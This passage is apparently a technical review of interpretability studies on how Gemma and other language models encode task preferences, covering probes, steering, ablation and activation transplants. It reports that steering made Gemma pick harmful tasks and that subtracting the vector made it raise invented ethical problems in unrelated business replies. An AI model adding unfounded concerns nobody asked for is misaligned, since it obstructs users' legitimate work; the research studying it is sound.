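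Gilg and colleagues also told Gemma to play a cruel character, and the results were less uniform. At the end of a reply that carried out the task, the probe's scores were normally 4.52 points higher for benign tasks than for harmful ones, but 1.15 points lower when Gemma played the character. The text encoder's gap shrank but did not reverse. The probe's gap reversed only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, where the researchers had trained the probe, its gap shrank without reversing, and the text encoder separated harmful from benign tasks better than the probe did.

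### From layer to layer

Gilg and colleagues fitted separate probes at 20 layers of Gemma, from layer 2 to layer 59. The correlations from these probes are slightly lower than the headline figure of 0.867, so they are best compared with one another.

| Layers | Correlation with utility | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 17 | About 0.6 at layer 2, then rising smoothly | Loosely similar to one another, nearly orthogonal to the late directions |
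| 26 to 35 | Plateau, with peaks of 0.835 (role marker, layer 29) and 0.825 (end-of-turn token, layer 32) | Settles into a stable direction |
| 36 to 59 | Slow decline | Close to the direction on the plateau |

No layer stands out as the one where value first appears. At layer 2, information from the task has had very few chances to reach the end-of-turn token, so the correlation of 0.6 probably reflects individual words and topics.

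Gilg and colleagues also removed the probe's direction from the stored vectors at layer 32, trained a new probe on the remainder, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted the utilities of ordinary test tasks almost as well as the first one, but the correlation on unseen topics collapsed after the first removal. Many directions at layer 32 therefore carry topic-specific cues that a probe can use, but only the original direction generalises. The layer sweep has no separate curve for unseen topics, so it cannot show at which layer the generalising direction first appears.

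The early and late directions are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their cosine is close to 0. For comparison, directions chosen at random in a space of 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of 0. But a low cosine does not prove that two probes read different things, because a probe's weights also depend on which other features vary alongside value and have to be cancelled out. When Gilg and colleagues trained probes on different personas, the average cosine between the probes was only 0.09, although each probe predicted the other personas' utilities to some extent.

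They therefore also applied each layer's probe to the vectors of other layers. From layer 26 onward, the probes worked almost as well on one another's layers as on their own. Probes from early layers did poorly on late layers, and probes from late layers did poorly on early ones. The network may rewrite value into a new direction in its middle layers, or it may first compute value there, in which case the early probes only estimate it from content.

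*The Value Axis* (2026) reports a similar break in Qwen3-8B, where the directions before and after layer 13 are nearly orthogonal. That study uses "value" to mean whether the model is on the right track, not the utility of an option.

The best layers for reading value differ from the best layers for intervening. Steering Gemma's choices works at layers 17 to 26, mostly before the plateau.

### Turn-boundary tokens and task tokens

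On Gemma, Gilg and colleagues compared four places to read from: the end-of-turn token, the role marker, the final newline, and the average over all of the task's own tokens. The first three gave correlations within 0.01 of one another, and the average did visibly worse. On Qwen, the role marker and final newline did slightly better than the end-of-turn token, and they did not test the average.

This could mean that value forms only once the task has ended, but averaging alone could also produce the gap. At "Write a scene", the network has not yet processed "for a romantic comedy", so the scene could still be a tragedy. The average includes these early tokens along with the final ones. The task's last token would make a fairer comparison, because by then the network has processed the whole task, but it was not one of the four places.

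The end-of-turn token also has a different role when a prompt contains two tasks. In a single-task prompt, it closes a request the model is about to answer, but in the pairwise template it comes only after both tasks. A probe trained on single tasks might therefore work less well at either task's tokens in the pairwise prompt, even if the network stores values there.

### Value without a comparison

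When the network processes the romantic comedy task by itself, there is no second task to compare it with. The probe results therefore show that Gemma represents something like a task's value, but they cannot show that it compares values. The researchers make the comparison outside the network by subtracting one estimate from another. In the earlier post, this subtraction predicted 77% of Gemma's choices, compared with a ceiling of about 87% set by how well the utilities fit the choices.

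According to the post, the activations come from single-task prompts. A commenter suggested that the probe might detect what is likely to appear in the answer, whether or not the model is choosing between tasks. The author replied that the probe has no mechanism for scoring one task relative to another. This answers the question about choice, but the probe might still measure how ready the model is to carry out a request.

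The results make stored values more plausible, because a network that can evaluate one task alone could evaluate the first of two options before the second appears. But the results don't show whether it does this, or whether it then uses the value it computed.

*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) has a similar limit. It estimates the long-run value of a candidate next token from the vector at that token, but it adds only one candidate to the text at a time.

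Other studies probe prompts that contain a choice, but at tokens near the end of the prompt. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reads incentives at the token just before the option letter. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reads activations at the last five tokens of the prompt. It also fits and evaluates its probes on the same prompts. In both studies, the network has already processed every option by the probed positions, so the readings do not show what it stored at each option.

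### Reading two options in the same prompt

An older study did read at the options. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, asked language models which of two words or phrases was more positive, such as "sad" or "happy". They recorded the vector at the last token of each word, with both words in the same prompt, and fitted the probe

logit P(α over β) = θ · (hα − hβ)

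where hα and hβ are the two vectors, θ is the learned direction, and logit p is log(p / (1 − p)).

Tang and colleagues trained probes on 13 models, using actions, emotions and pairs of integers. They used each model's own answers as labels where it answered reliably, and human labels otherwise. Probes on layers between 30% and 60% of the way through the network averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 84% for the other layers. Gemma's plateau, at 42% to 56% of its depth, falls in the same range. They wanted to uncover social biases by applying the probes to pairs that the models refuse to rank, such as nationalities. The training pairs mostly have an obvious right answer, so the study is only a loose precedent for work on preferences between tasks.

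### Why a linear probe cannot detect a comparison

A linear probe on the difference between two vectors a and b always satisfies

w · (a − b) = w · a − w · b

The right-hand side scores each option separately and then subtracts one score from the other. The probe can therefore predict choices perfectly even if neither vector contains information about the other option.

The reverse inference also fails when both options are in the same prompt. Suppose the organising tips (utility 1.28) come first and the romantic comedy (1.99) second. If the network stores separate values along w, the probe's score for the tips over the comedy is 1.28 − 1.99 = −0.71. If the network compares the options early, the tips' vector might hold nothing along w and the comedy's vector might hold the result, +0.71. The score is then 0 − 0.71 = −0.71. The two scores also match if the order is reversed.

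Reading only the second option's vector while changing the first option, as in the patching test for early comparison, would show whether that vector holds a stored value or a finished comparison. If the first option changes from the bribery request to the comedy and the tips stay second, a stored value at the tips stays at 1.28, but a finished comparison falls from 1.28 to −0.71. Tang and colleagues' probe combines the readings from both words, so its accuracy does not distinguish the two.

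In principle, cyclic preferences would also expose a comparison that separate scores cannot explain. Around any loop of three options, the probe's differences sum to zero:

w · (a − b) + w · (b − c) + w · (c − a) = 0

No linear probe that scores each option separately can reproduce a preference for a over b, b over c and c over a, because the three score differences sum to zero and so can't all be positive. But such cycles are rare in the largest models, so this limitation should cause very few errors there.

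### A study that withdrew its evidence for comparison

Kirin (2026) makes this argument in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* while correcting the paper's first version. The model is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The data are pairs of chatbot replies, one of which a person preferred, so the study concerns human preferences rather than the model's own.

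The first version concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, because a linear probe on their differences did far better than one on single replies. The third version retracts that evidence.

| Readout | Accuracy in version 1 | Accuracy in version 3 | Main problem in version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear evaluator using both replies | 95.2% | 64.7% | The preferred reply always came first in the test |
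| Linear probe on the difference | 84.5% | 61.5% | Training pairs reappeared in the test with their sign reversed |
| Linear probe labelling single replies | 21.75% | 54.9% | One reply of a pair was often in training and the other in the test |

The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin reran the original test, accuracy was 94.9% when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. The 64.7% comes from averaging the scores over both orders.

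The linear probe's data contained each pair twice, once as a − b and once as b − a with the opposite label. If one copy is in the training set, a probe that has memorised it automatically gets the other right. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which probes the difference between a chosen and a rejected reply, also builds mirrored examples. Mirroring is safe only if both copies of a pair are in the training set or both are in the test set.

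After the corrections, the probe trained on differences picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs, and the probe trained on single replies picked it in 60.8% of the same pairs. The gap could be due to chance. Both probes rank a pair by w · a − w · b and differ only in how Kirin trained them, so neither result could show whether preference is relational.

Kirin then tested two small nonlinear networks. One scores each reply separately and subtracts, f(a) − f(b). The other takes both vectors together and can use any relation between them. Its score is ½[g(a, b) − g(b, a)], which changes sign when the replies are swapped, so it can't favour the first reply because of its position. The separate network reached 64.9% and the joint one 65.6%. The 95% interval for this 0.7-point difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4, which Kirin counts as unresolved under a rule fixed before the test. In two secondary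 comparisons, the joint network's lead was −0.3 and 0.0 points.

Even if the joint network had clearly done better, that would not have shown that Ouro compares replies. Ouro processed each reply in a separate run, so neither vector could contain a comparison with the other reply. The result would only have shown that a network outside the model can extract more from the two vectors together.

The test would also be inconclusive on a prompt containing both options. If the second option's vector already encoded the result of the comparison, the separate scorer could get the answer from that vector alone, and the joint network would have no advantage.

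### Looking for comparison without a value probe

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) uses a different method that needs no utilities. At each layer, the method subtracts the prompt's average vector from the vector at every token, then computes the covariance between each pair of positions. A high covariance means two positions differ from the average in similar ways.

Eliasof summarises each layer by its effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the variation between positions. If k patterns contribute equally, the effective rank is k. Across 14 models and 12 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, the effective rank is lowest in the middle layers and rises again in the late ones. In the late layers, covariance also reappears between the context and the options and, on some tasks, between the options themselves. The model's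 ability to tell good answers from bad ones is strongest after the layer where the effective rank is lowest.

Eliasof interprets this as compression followed by comparison. The timing is suggestive, but covariance between options is weak evidence that the network compares their values. Two cheese recipes would probably have similar vectors even if the network had not compared them. The measure is also symmetric, so it cannot show which option's tokens hold a comparison.

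Changing the internal representation of one option around the minimum can also shift which option the model prefers. This shows that the internal states at an option affect the model's later computation, but the model could be using either the option's content or its value.

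## Adding and removing a value direction

To test whether the network uses the value that a probe reads, researchers change that value while the model runs. If Gemma's choice depends on the value at a task's tokens, raising that value should make Gemma choose the task more often, and erasing it should disrupt Gemma's choices. When Gilg and colleagues tried both with the preference vector, raising and lowering it controlled nearly every choice, but erasing it changed almost none.

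### Steering both tasks at once

At every token of a task, Gilg and colleagues replaced the residual stream vector x at one layer with

x + c · N · v

where v is the preference vector scaled to length one, N is the average length of the residual stream vectors at that layer, and c is the dose. In the main experiment they added the vector to one task and subtracted the same amount from the other. In the running example, with c = 0.06 and the organising tips as the steered task, the vectors at "State three tips for staying organized" each move along v by 6% of a typical vector's length. Those at "Write a scene for a romantic comedy" move equally far the other way.

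The researchers picked layer 23 in trial runs on 50 pairs of tasks, then measured the effect on a separate sample of 150 pairs, balanced between harmful and benign tasks. They ran each pair in both orders and steered in favour of each task in turn, which gave 600 responses for each dose c. When Gemma made a choice, it chose the steered task about 1% of the time at c = −0.06 and about 99% at c = +0.06. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other benign, so steering could make the model choose the harmful task. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

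The two extremes are the same result. Steering the tips up and steering the comedy down both mean adding to the tips and subtracting from the comedy, so a figure of 1% at one end implies 99% at the other.

The test was not fully independent of the trial runs, because two pairs appeared in both samples and 38 of the 150 test pairs contained a task from the trials. Gilg and colleagues also chose the endpoint of 0.06 after seeing the results, partly because the replies became less coherent at higher doses. Neither problem could plausibly produce a change from 1% to 99%.

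The paper's main text and the caption of its steering figure both describe steering on the tasks' own tokens, but one appendix gives the end-of-turn token as the steering position.

### Steering one task at a time

When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of the two tasks, the swing between the extremes fell to 0.498. Some weakening is expected, because steering one task opens a gap of c between the two, half the 2c gap from steering both.

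When both tasks were benign, subtracting the vector from one task brought its share of choices close to zero, but adding the vector barely raised that share above 50%, the average without steering. When a pair included a harmful task, adding and subtracting had effects of roughly equal size.

If a later position subtracted one stored number from the other, raising a task's number by c would help it as much as lowering the number by c would hurt it. The researchers suggest that the scale saturates, because Gemma already values most benign tasks highly. Suppose the later computation registers no utility above 2. The comedy, at 1.99, could then gain almost nothing from a positive dose. The tips could rise from 1.28 to 2, which would only bring them level with the comedy. The result when Gemma played the cruel character fits this explanation. Adding the vector to one of two benign tasks then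 raised its share above 70%, presumably because benign tasks started lower and had more room to rise.

Given this lopsidedness, most of the effect behind the 99% figure for benign pairs must come from subtracting the vector from the other task.

The published figures for the benign pairs pool the two slots, but they imply that subtraction works in both. If it worked only on the second task, a model without a slot bias would still choose a steered first task about half the time, and the pooled share would settle near 25%, but it approached zero. Later positions must therefore still use information from the first task's tokens after layer 23. These positions could be the second task's tokens or those after both tasks, and separate layer sweeps for the two slots would help to tell which. If the second task's tokens collect the first task's value for an early comparison, steering the first task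 should stop working at a lower layer than steering the second.

### The layers that respond

Gilg and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment at 20 layers, using a dose of 0.05 and each layer's own probe direction. The effect rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. They describe it as concentrated in layers 17 to 26.

The failures below and above this range probably have different causes. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so it should still be present when later positions read the task. The failure at early layers is more likely due to the vector's direction, because the early probe directions are nearly orthogonal to the later ones and the layers that read value may not respond to them. Adding the layer-23 direction at layer 10 would test this.

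Steering the tasks' tokens stops working above the range, probably because the information that later positions use has already been copied from those tokens. Patches at the end-of-turn token take effect at about the layers where steering stops working, which also suggests that the information has moved by then. A wrong direction is an unlikely explanation, because the direction is stable above the range and the probes are most accurate there.

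### Why the earlier experiment found a much smaller effect

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports steering Gemma by adding a probe direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. The most effective steering strength shifted the probability of choosing Task A by only about 17%.

| | Earlier post | Gilg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steered tokens | Both tasks' tokens | Both tasks' tokens |
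| Token used to train the probe | The one that opens the model's turn | End-of-turn token |
| Layer of the probe | 31 | 23 |
| Dose | 3% of the average length | Up to 6% |
| Pairs | 300, each task chosen 20–80% of the time | 150, balanced for harm |
| Result | Shift of about 17% | From about 1% to about 99% |

Both experiments steer the same tokens, so the choice of tokens cannot explain the gap between their results. The token used to train the probe probably doesn't explain it either, because probes trained on different tokens at the turn boundary perform almost equally well. Stronger steering would not have improved the earlier result, because the effect peaked at 3%.

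Close pairs should be easier to steer than lopsided ones, so the selection of pairs would normally favour the earlier experiment. But the author pooled both orders when selecting pairs, so a pair on which Gemma always picks the first slot looks like an even split. Such pairs may resist steering by value.

The layer is the most convincing explanation for the small effect. The post does not give the layer of the intervention, but the direction comes from a probe at layer 31. If the intervention was also at layer 31, it came after the range in which steering works well and before layer 35, where steering fails completely. Given the later sweep, we would expect a small remaining effect there.

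The same explanation could account for a second result in the post. The author asked Gemma to rate 200 tasks one at a time and steered at different tokens. Steering the task's own tokens had no noticeable effect. Steering the token that opens the model's turn moved the ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good", and the shift was clear in two of the three response formats. By layer 31, later positions may have stopped drawing information from the task's tokens but still draw it from the turn-opening token.

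Steering so close to the reply might instead make any answer more positive, whatever the task. Steering during the reply itself gave almost the same ratings, which supports this explanation. A general increase in positivity could not explain the pairwise result, because the researchers steered the two tasks in opposite directions. Steering the task's tokens at layer 23 would help to decide between the explanations for the ratings. If those tokens hold a value that the model uses for both ratings and choices, the ratings should change.

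### Value or prominence

Steering could also make the model choose a task more often by making the task more prominent, and so more likely to be written about, without making it seem better. Testing this requires a question to which the better option is the wrong answer.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the finished conversation through the model again, steering only at the tokens of the turns about one zone. The steering direction was the average activation on passages describing good states minus the average on passages describing bad ones, after removing the main sources of variation in neutral text. They then turned the steering off and had the model choose a zone. The text was identical at every steering strength, so the steering could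 affect the choice only through the internal states it had changed at earlier tokens.

In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other. In one example from OLMo-2-32B, the steered zone's lead in log probability rose from 1.78 to 3.53. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. If steering had only made the zone more prominent, the model should have named it more often in answer to both questions.

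The model also seems to attach the value to the option rather than to the visitor. In the three models tested, steering passages about visits by a person called Maya moved the model's own choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering passages about the model's own visits. This resembles the stored-values account, although the options here were arbitrary labels described in several passages of text.

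Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect. Berg and Kaiser steered every model at its middle layer, which is layer 31 in Gemma, so the same timing problem may apply. But at large doses, positive or negative, Gemma's preference also shifted away from the steered zone, and it became worse at recalling what it had written there. The steering could therefore have disrupted the model enough to hide a real effect.

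Gilg and colleagues also found that steering with the preference vector could make Gemma choose benign tasks while it played the cruel character, against the character's instructions. Across six characters, the average swing with both tasks steered was 0.90. In another test, they subtracted the vector in long business prompts that contained no ethical problem. Gemma raised an invented problem in 49% of replies when they subtracted it at the passage that could have contained one, but in only 2% when they subtracted it at a neutral passage of similar length, so the effect depends on what the steered words describe.

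A direction can represent something positive without increasing an option's selection when added to its tokens. *The Value Axis* compares two directions in Qwen3-8B when the model is prompted to pick one item from a short list. One, the boundary axis, contrasts text written after positive feedback with text written before it. Adding it to an item's tokens raised the item's selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. The other tracks whether the model's own work is going well, and adding it never increased selection. Confidence in a course of action therefore seems to be separate from an option's appeal, at least in this model.

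*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes 171 emotion directions, extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing its activations on stories about different emotions, according to Gilg and colleagues. Berg and Kaiser summarise the paper as showing that these representations predict and causally influence the model's preferences. What this implies about where the model reads or compares values depends on which tokens receive the emotion vector. Adding the vector only at one activity's words would test whether the model reads a value from that activity, whereas adding it throughout the prompt could change how the model weighs both activities.

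### A larger model that did not respond

Gilg and colleagues also tried to steer Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted utilities better in Qwen than at Gemma's steering layer, with a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874, but steering had much less effect. Across ten pairs and six layers, the swings at the standard dose ranged from −0.05 to +0.06, while the largest in Gemma was 0.94. At layer 38, where the probe was most accurate, they also tried larger doses, up to an added vector twice as long as a typical residual stream vector. The swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 and did not grow steadily with the dose.

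The researchers suggest that the architecture may be responsible, because Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. They cite earlier work that regained control over similar models by influencing which blocks are selected.

The choice of layers is another possible explanation. Steering was effective in Gemma at layers 17 to 26 of 62, which are 27% to 42% of the way through the network. The six layers tested in Qwen were at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%. If Qwen reads option values at about the same relative depth as Gemma, the scan skipped the entire range. The tests with larger doses would also have missed it, because they used layer 38, which corresponds to about layer 49 in Gemma, well above the point where steering collapses.

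Ten pairs are enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's at the tested layers, but the experiment did not test layers 13 to 23 of Qwen. It does show that steering can work poorly at the layer with the most accurate probe. The same is true to a lesser degree in Gemma, where the best steering layer is nine layers below the best probe layer.

### Removing the direction

If the network needs the preference vector to choose, removing it should disrupt the choices. Gilg and colleagues removed it by replacing each residual stream vector x with

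x − (v · x) v

which sets the component along v to zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. They did this at every token in the prompt, at one or more layers, and had Gemma choose three times per pair. They then compared the most frequent choice with the one Gemma made without the intervention.

The choices agreed in 98% to 99% of pairs at every layer tested, including layer 23, where steering is most effective. When the researchers removed one of five random directions instead, agreement fell to between 75% and 96%.

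*The Steerable Self*, a study of personality traits in small Llama models, found a similar difference between adding and removing a direction. Adding one changed the expression of a trait in proportion to the amount added, but removing one did not work reliably. Steering with a probe's direction was also unreliable there, so Gemma's response to a probe direction may be unusually strong.

### Why the choices survive

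One explanation is redundancy. After the first probe direction is removed, new probes still predict utility on ordinary tasks, though not on unseen topics. But the second direction encodes more than which topics are popular, because across about 20 personas its median correlation with the persona's utilities was 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the first direction.

This makes redundancy plausible but does not show that it exists where steering acts, which is on the tasks' tokens around layer 23. The repeated removal used activations at the end-of-turn token in layer 32.

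There is a simpler way for value to survive, because the direction that best predicts utility can differ from the one in which the network stores it. Suppose two units in the network hold

x₁ = u + n and x₂ = n

where u is the task's utility and n is some unrelated feature. The best probe is x₁ − x₂, which recovers u exactly. Suppose also that the later layers use only x₁.

| | Tips (u = 1.28, n = 0.1) | Comedy (u = 1.99, n = 0.3) | Choice |
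|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ without intervention | 1.38 | 2.29 | Comedy |
| x₁ after removing the probe direction | 0.74 | 1.30 | Comedy |
| x₁ after steering the comedy down by 2 | 1.38 | 0.88 | Tips |

Removing the probe direction turns both units into u/2 + n. Half of the utility remains in x₁, so the network still chooses the comedy. Steering the comedy by −2 along the same direction lowers its x₁ by 1.41 and flips the choice. In this small network, steering changes the choice and removal doesn't, even though there is only one stored copy of value and no later layer restores what was removed. A new probe would still pick up u/2 + n after the removal, but it would be less reliable on tasks where n behaves differently. This resembles the good predictions on ordinary tasks and the poor ones on unseen topics.

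The model could also compensate for the removal. After the direction is removed at layer 23, later layers could write it again, because the tasks' content is still present. Other components could also restore the choice through self-repair. Removing the direction at every layer from 17 upward and checking whether the choices change would test the first possibility. Measuring the logit difference just after the removal and in later layers would help test the second, because repair should show a loss followed by a recovery. The agreement figures would not reveal either, because they measure only the final choice.

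Removing a single random direction changed the choice on 4% to 25% of pairs, which suggests that removing one direction from a space of 5,376 dimensions can matter. Gilg and colleagues also consider the possibility that such a change is too small to matter, and they regard this as consistent with their data. That explanation works only if the preference vector accounts for less of the residual stream than a random direction does.

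### Why a random direction does more harm

Adding a random direction had no measured effect on choices, but removing one had a clear effect. Part of the explanation is that the two experiments measure different things. The steering experiment measures how often the model picks the steered task. If a random vector changed a fifth of the choices, half towards the steered task and half away from it, this measure would stay the same. The removal experiment counts every changed choice, whatever its direction. A random vector could therefore disturb choices in both experiments but be detected only in the removal experiment.

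Steering also changes only the task tokens, whereas removal changes every token, including those in the instruction and at the end of the message. Removing a random direction may interfere with how the network follows the instruction or with its slot preference. If so, many of the changed choices should favour one slot regardless of the tasks. Sorting the changes by slot would show whether this happened.

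This still does not explain why removing the preference vector does less damage than removing a random direction. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a random direction can overlap with some of the many directions the network uses for the choice. That helps explain why removing a random direction does damage, but it is a weaker explanation of why removing the preference vector does less, because the preference vector is supposed to be one of those directions.

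The amount removed may matter more. Although both interventions remove a single dimension, removing a random direction typically changes a vector by about 1.4% of its length, while removing the preference vector could change it by much less. This would happen if most of a vector's length came from a large component that hardly varies between tasks. A random direction would remove its usual share of that component at every token. The preference vector would mostly exclude it, because putting weight on a component that does not vary doesn't improve a probe's predictions, and ridge regression penalises unnecessary weights. This conjecture is easy to test by comparing the average size of v · x with the same quantity for random directions. A fair control would use random directions that remove as much as the preference vector does.

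### A direction that can move a choice but is not needed for it

The steering results show that some later computation uses the preference vector at a task's tokens and links the change to the right task, so value can reach the choice through those tokens. The removal results show that ordinary choices do not depend on this one direction. They may still depend on value at the tasks' tokens, because other directions there can carry it after the removal, as in the two-unit example.

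The preference vector may also play almost no part in ordinary choices and matter only at doses that never occur in normal use. Steering both tasks at 0.06 separates them by 12% of a typical vector's length, nearly nine times the typical size of a random component. Gilg and colleagues express the dose relative to that length, so it is unclear how it compares with the natural gap between two tasks along v. A better-matched test would swap only the tasks' natural components along v, giving the tips the comedy's value and the comedy the tips' value. If this reversed the choice, the preference vector would be sufficient to change choices at ordinary strength. If it had no effect while doses several times larger did, the 99% result would be better evidence of what the network can respond to than of how it usually chooses.

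To test whether the network needs value information at the tasks' tokens, researchers would have to remove a larger set of directions there, in every layer that later positions read from, and compare the result with that of random sets that remove just as much. The set would need to contain most of the information about utility and little else. Otherwise, a loss of preference could simply result from removing information about what the tasks were.

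Steering can also succeed at one token position even if the model makes its decision at another. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studies prompts with two source documents and steers the final prompt tokens and the beginning of the answer along a direction associated with which document the model relies on. In a Qwen model, steering at layer 13 raised the share of answers based on the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and reversing the sign lowered it to 32.2%. With a random direction, the share stayed between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma, where steering changed 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction. Steering near the answer may alter a choice the model has already made, whereas steering a task's tokens changes an input to that choice. If a network first evaluates the options and then stores its decision near the answer, steering at either position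 should affect the answer.

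## Transplanting the end-of-turn state between prompts with swapped options

A transplant uses a state the network produced itself, whereas a strong steering effect may only show what the network can respond to. In an appendix, Gilg and colleagues copied Gemma's state at the end-of-turn token into a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order, and more than half the choices changed. They offer this as tentative evidence that Gemma has already stored its choice at that token when the reply begins, and that later layers read it from there.

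### The main experiment

The researchers took 100 tasks spread across the range of utilities and formed all 4,950 possible pairs. They ran each pair in both orders, with five trials per order. The reversed prompt served as the donor for each ordering, so every pair supplied two transplants.

In the running example, the recipient prompt lists the organising tips first. Gemma prefers the romantic comedy in both orders, so a flip here means that it switches from the comedy to the tips.

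When the patch was applied at all layers at once, the choice flipped in 56.9% of 9,611 orderings. Showing 4,950 pairs in both orders gives 9,900 orderings, so 289 are missing. The stated exclusions are 0.7% for replies that could not be parsed and 0.5% for ambiguous unpatched choices. If both percentages refer to orderings, they account for only about 120 of the missing ones. The rate over all 9,900 would be between 55% and 58% whether or not the choice flipped in the missing orderings, so the gap hardly matters.

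The pooled flip rate of 56.9% is not far above the 50% we would expect if the patch destroyed the comparison and left Gemma to guess. With so many orderings, the difference from 50% can't be chance, but disruption could still account for many of the flips. The pooled rate can't separate these explanations, but the existing data could help if broken down by pair, because each pair was tested in both directions. If Gemma prefers the comedy in both orders, a transplanted slot code should flip its choice in both, while a patch that made Gemma fall back on a favourite slot would flip exactly one. Independent random flips at the observed rate would flip both orderings in 32% of pairs, one in 49% and neither in 19%.

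### One layer at a time

The researchers also patched single layers, using 932 orderings for each. The flip rate was near zero up to layer 24, rose over layers 25 to 27, stayed above half from layer 28 to layer 34, and dropped to near zero at layer 35. The caption of their plot gives the range of the sweep as layers 25 to 39, so it is unclear how many orderings support the near-zero rate reported for layers below 25.

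Each patch also replaced the newline after the end-of-turn token. That newline can attend to the end-of-turn token, so it might have held its own copy of the choice. But in a pilot, patching the newline alone had no effect, and the flips disappeared when the researchers left the end-of-turn token out of the patch. This control does not cover the template's three remaining tokens.

The drop at layer 35 means that the layers above it take little from the end-of-turn token that affects the choice. Gilg and colleagues write that the drop shows only that the read is over by layer 35, and that it could happen anywhere in layers 28 to 34. Their results seem to narrow this down further. A patch at layer 34 can affect later positions only through the attention blocks above it, and it still flips more than half of the choices, so anything those positions had read from the token in lower layers had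 not settled the choices that flipped. A patch at layer 35 does almost nothing, so the decisive read must come at the very top of the range. If the patch replaces a layer's output, this read happens in the attention block of layer 35. Later positions may also read from the token in lower layers, but the read at the top can override those earlier ones.

Layer 35 is also one of Gemma's global-attention layers, if the numbering starts at zero. This could be a coincidence, because in short prompts the local layers can attend to the same tokens. Blocking attention to the end-of-turn token in layer 35 alone, and then in its neighbours, would test whether global attention matters here.

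### Slot code or identity code

Swapping the order of the options does not show whether the token encodes a slot or a particular task. The follow-up experiment therefore started from 200 orderings and also changed other features of the prompts, again patching all layers. The table compares its results with the predictions for a pair on which Gemma has a consistent preference.

| Change besides the order | Flip rate | Slot code predicts | Identity code predicts |
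|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 84% | Flip | No flip |
| Labels "Task A/B" become "Task 1/2" | About 75% | Flip | No flip |
| One task replaced (two versions) | Between 31% and 84% | Flip if the recipient's own choice is in the other slot | Flip only if the donor's choice is present and the recipient had rejected it |
| Both tasks replaced | About 31% | Flip if the recipient's own choice is in the other slot | No effect |

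Gilg and colleagues infer that the signal has two components. The first is positional, an instruction to pick whatever is in a given slot, and accounts for the 31% that remains when both tasks are new. The other 53 percentage points come from a task-identity component, which takes effect only when the donor's preferred task is one of the options. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the signal "splits cleanly" into these two parts, but in the current version they write only that the results suggest them.

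The positional part is plausible, but the argument for the identity part conflicts with the truth table for order swaps. If the transplanted state encodes which task was chosen, and Gemma prefers the same task in both orders, the transplant leaves the choice unchanged. A flip on such a pair produces the task that is less preferred in both prompts, so it must come from something tied to the slot or from disruption.

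The same problem affects the explanation for the high baseline. According to Gilg and colleagues, the flip is reliable when the recipient still contains the preferred task because the slot and identity cues agree. But in an order swap, these cues always disagree. If the donor picked the task in its first slot, that task is in the recipient's second slot, so a slot code favours the first slot and an identity code favours the second. This is true whether Gemma consistently prefers one task or merely follows the slot. If the token held a strong identity code, we would expect it to suppress flips on consistent pairs.

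Identity codes could produce many flips only if Gemma often chose by slot, picking different tasks in the two orders. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* allows a rough estimate of how often that happens. Its utilities accounted for about 87% of Gemma's choices. Utilities ignore order, so they should get about half of purely slot-driven choices wrong. If slot-driven choices caused all of the errors, about 13% of the total, they would make up about 26% of all choices. The true share among the 100 tasks is probably lower, because the earlier study deliberately compared tasks with close utilities.

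Even if all of that 26% flipped in the main experiment, the other 31 percentage points of the 56.9% would come from pairs with a consistent preference, where an identity code would cause no flips. At least 42% of the consistent pairs would then have flipped for another reason. This estimate is crude, but it makes a pure identity code very unlikely. The main experiment fits much better with information tied to the slots, either as a finished choice or as one value for each slot.

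### Why fewer choices flip when both tasks are new

If most of the effect comes from a slot code, the fall from 84% to 31% needs another explanation. It may be partly that fewer choices could flip with unrelated pairs. In an order swap with a consistent preference, the donor and recipient always pick opposite slots, so transplanting a perfect slot code would flip every choice. With an unrelated pair, the recipient should already pick the same slot as the donor about half the time. For example, if both would pick their first task, transplanting "first" changes nothing.

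A perfect slot code would therefore flip only about 50% of unrelated recipients, and one that succeeds 84% of the time would flip about 42%. This would reduce the difference to explain from 53 points to 11. The calculation assumes that the researchers did not select unrelated recipients whose choice was in the opposite slot. The appendix does not specify whether they did. If they did, the two rates are directly comparable and all 53 points remain to be explained.

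A slot code could also transfer poorly into an unrelated prompt, because the transplanted vector probably contains information about the donor's tasks as well as the choice. In an order swap, the recipient has the same tasks in a different order. In an unrelated prompt, the end-of-turn token might contain information about a maths problem and a recipe while the option tokens contain information about two pieces of fiction. Later positions can attend to both, and might give less weight to an end-of-turn state that doesn't match the options. The tasks' content would then affect how well the slot code transfers, even if the token doesn't store "pick this particular task".

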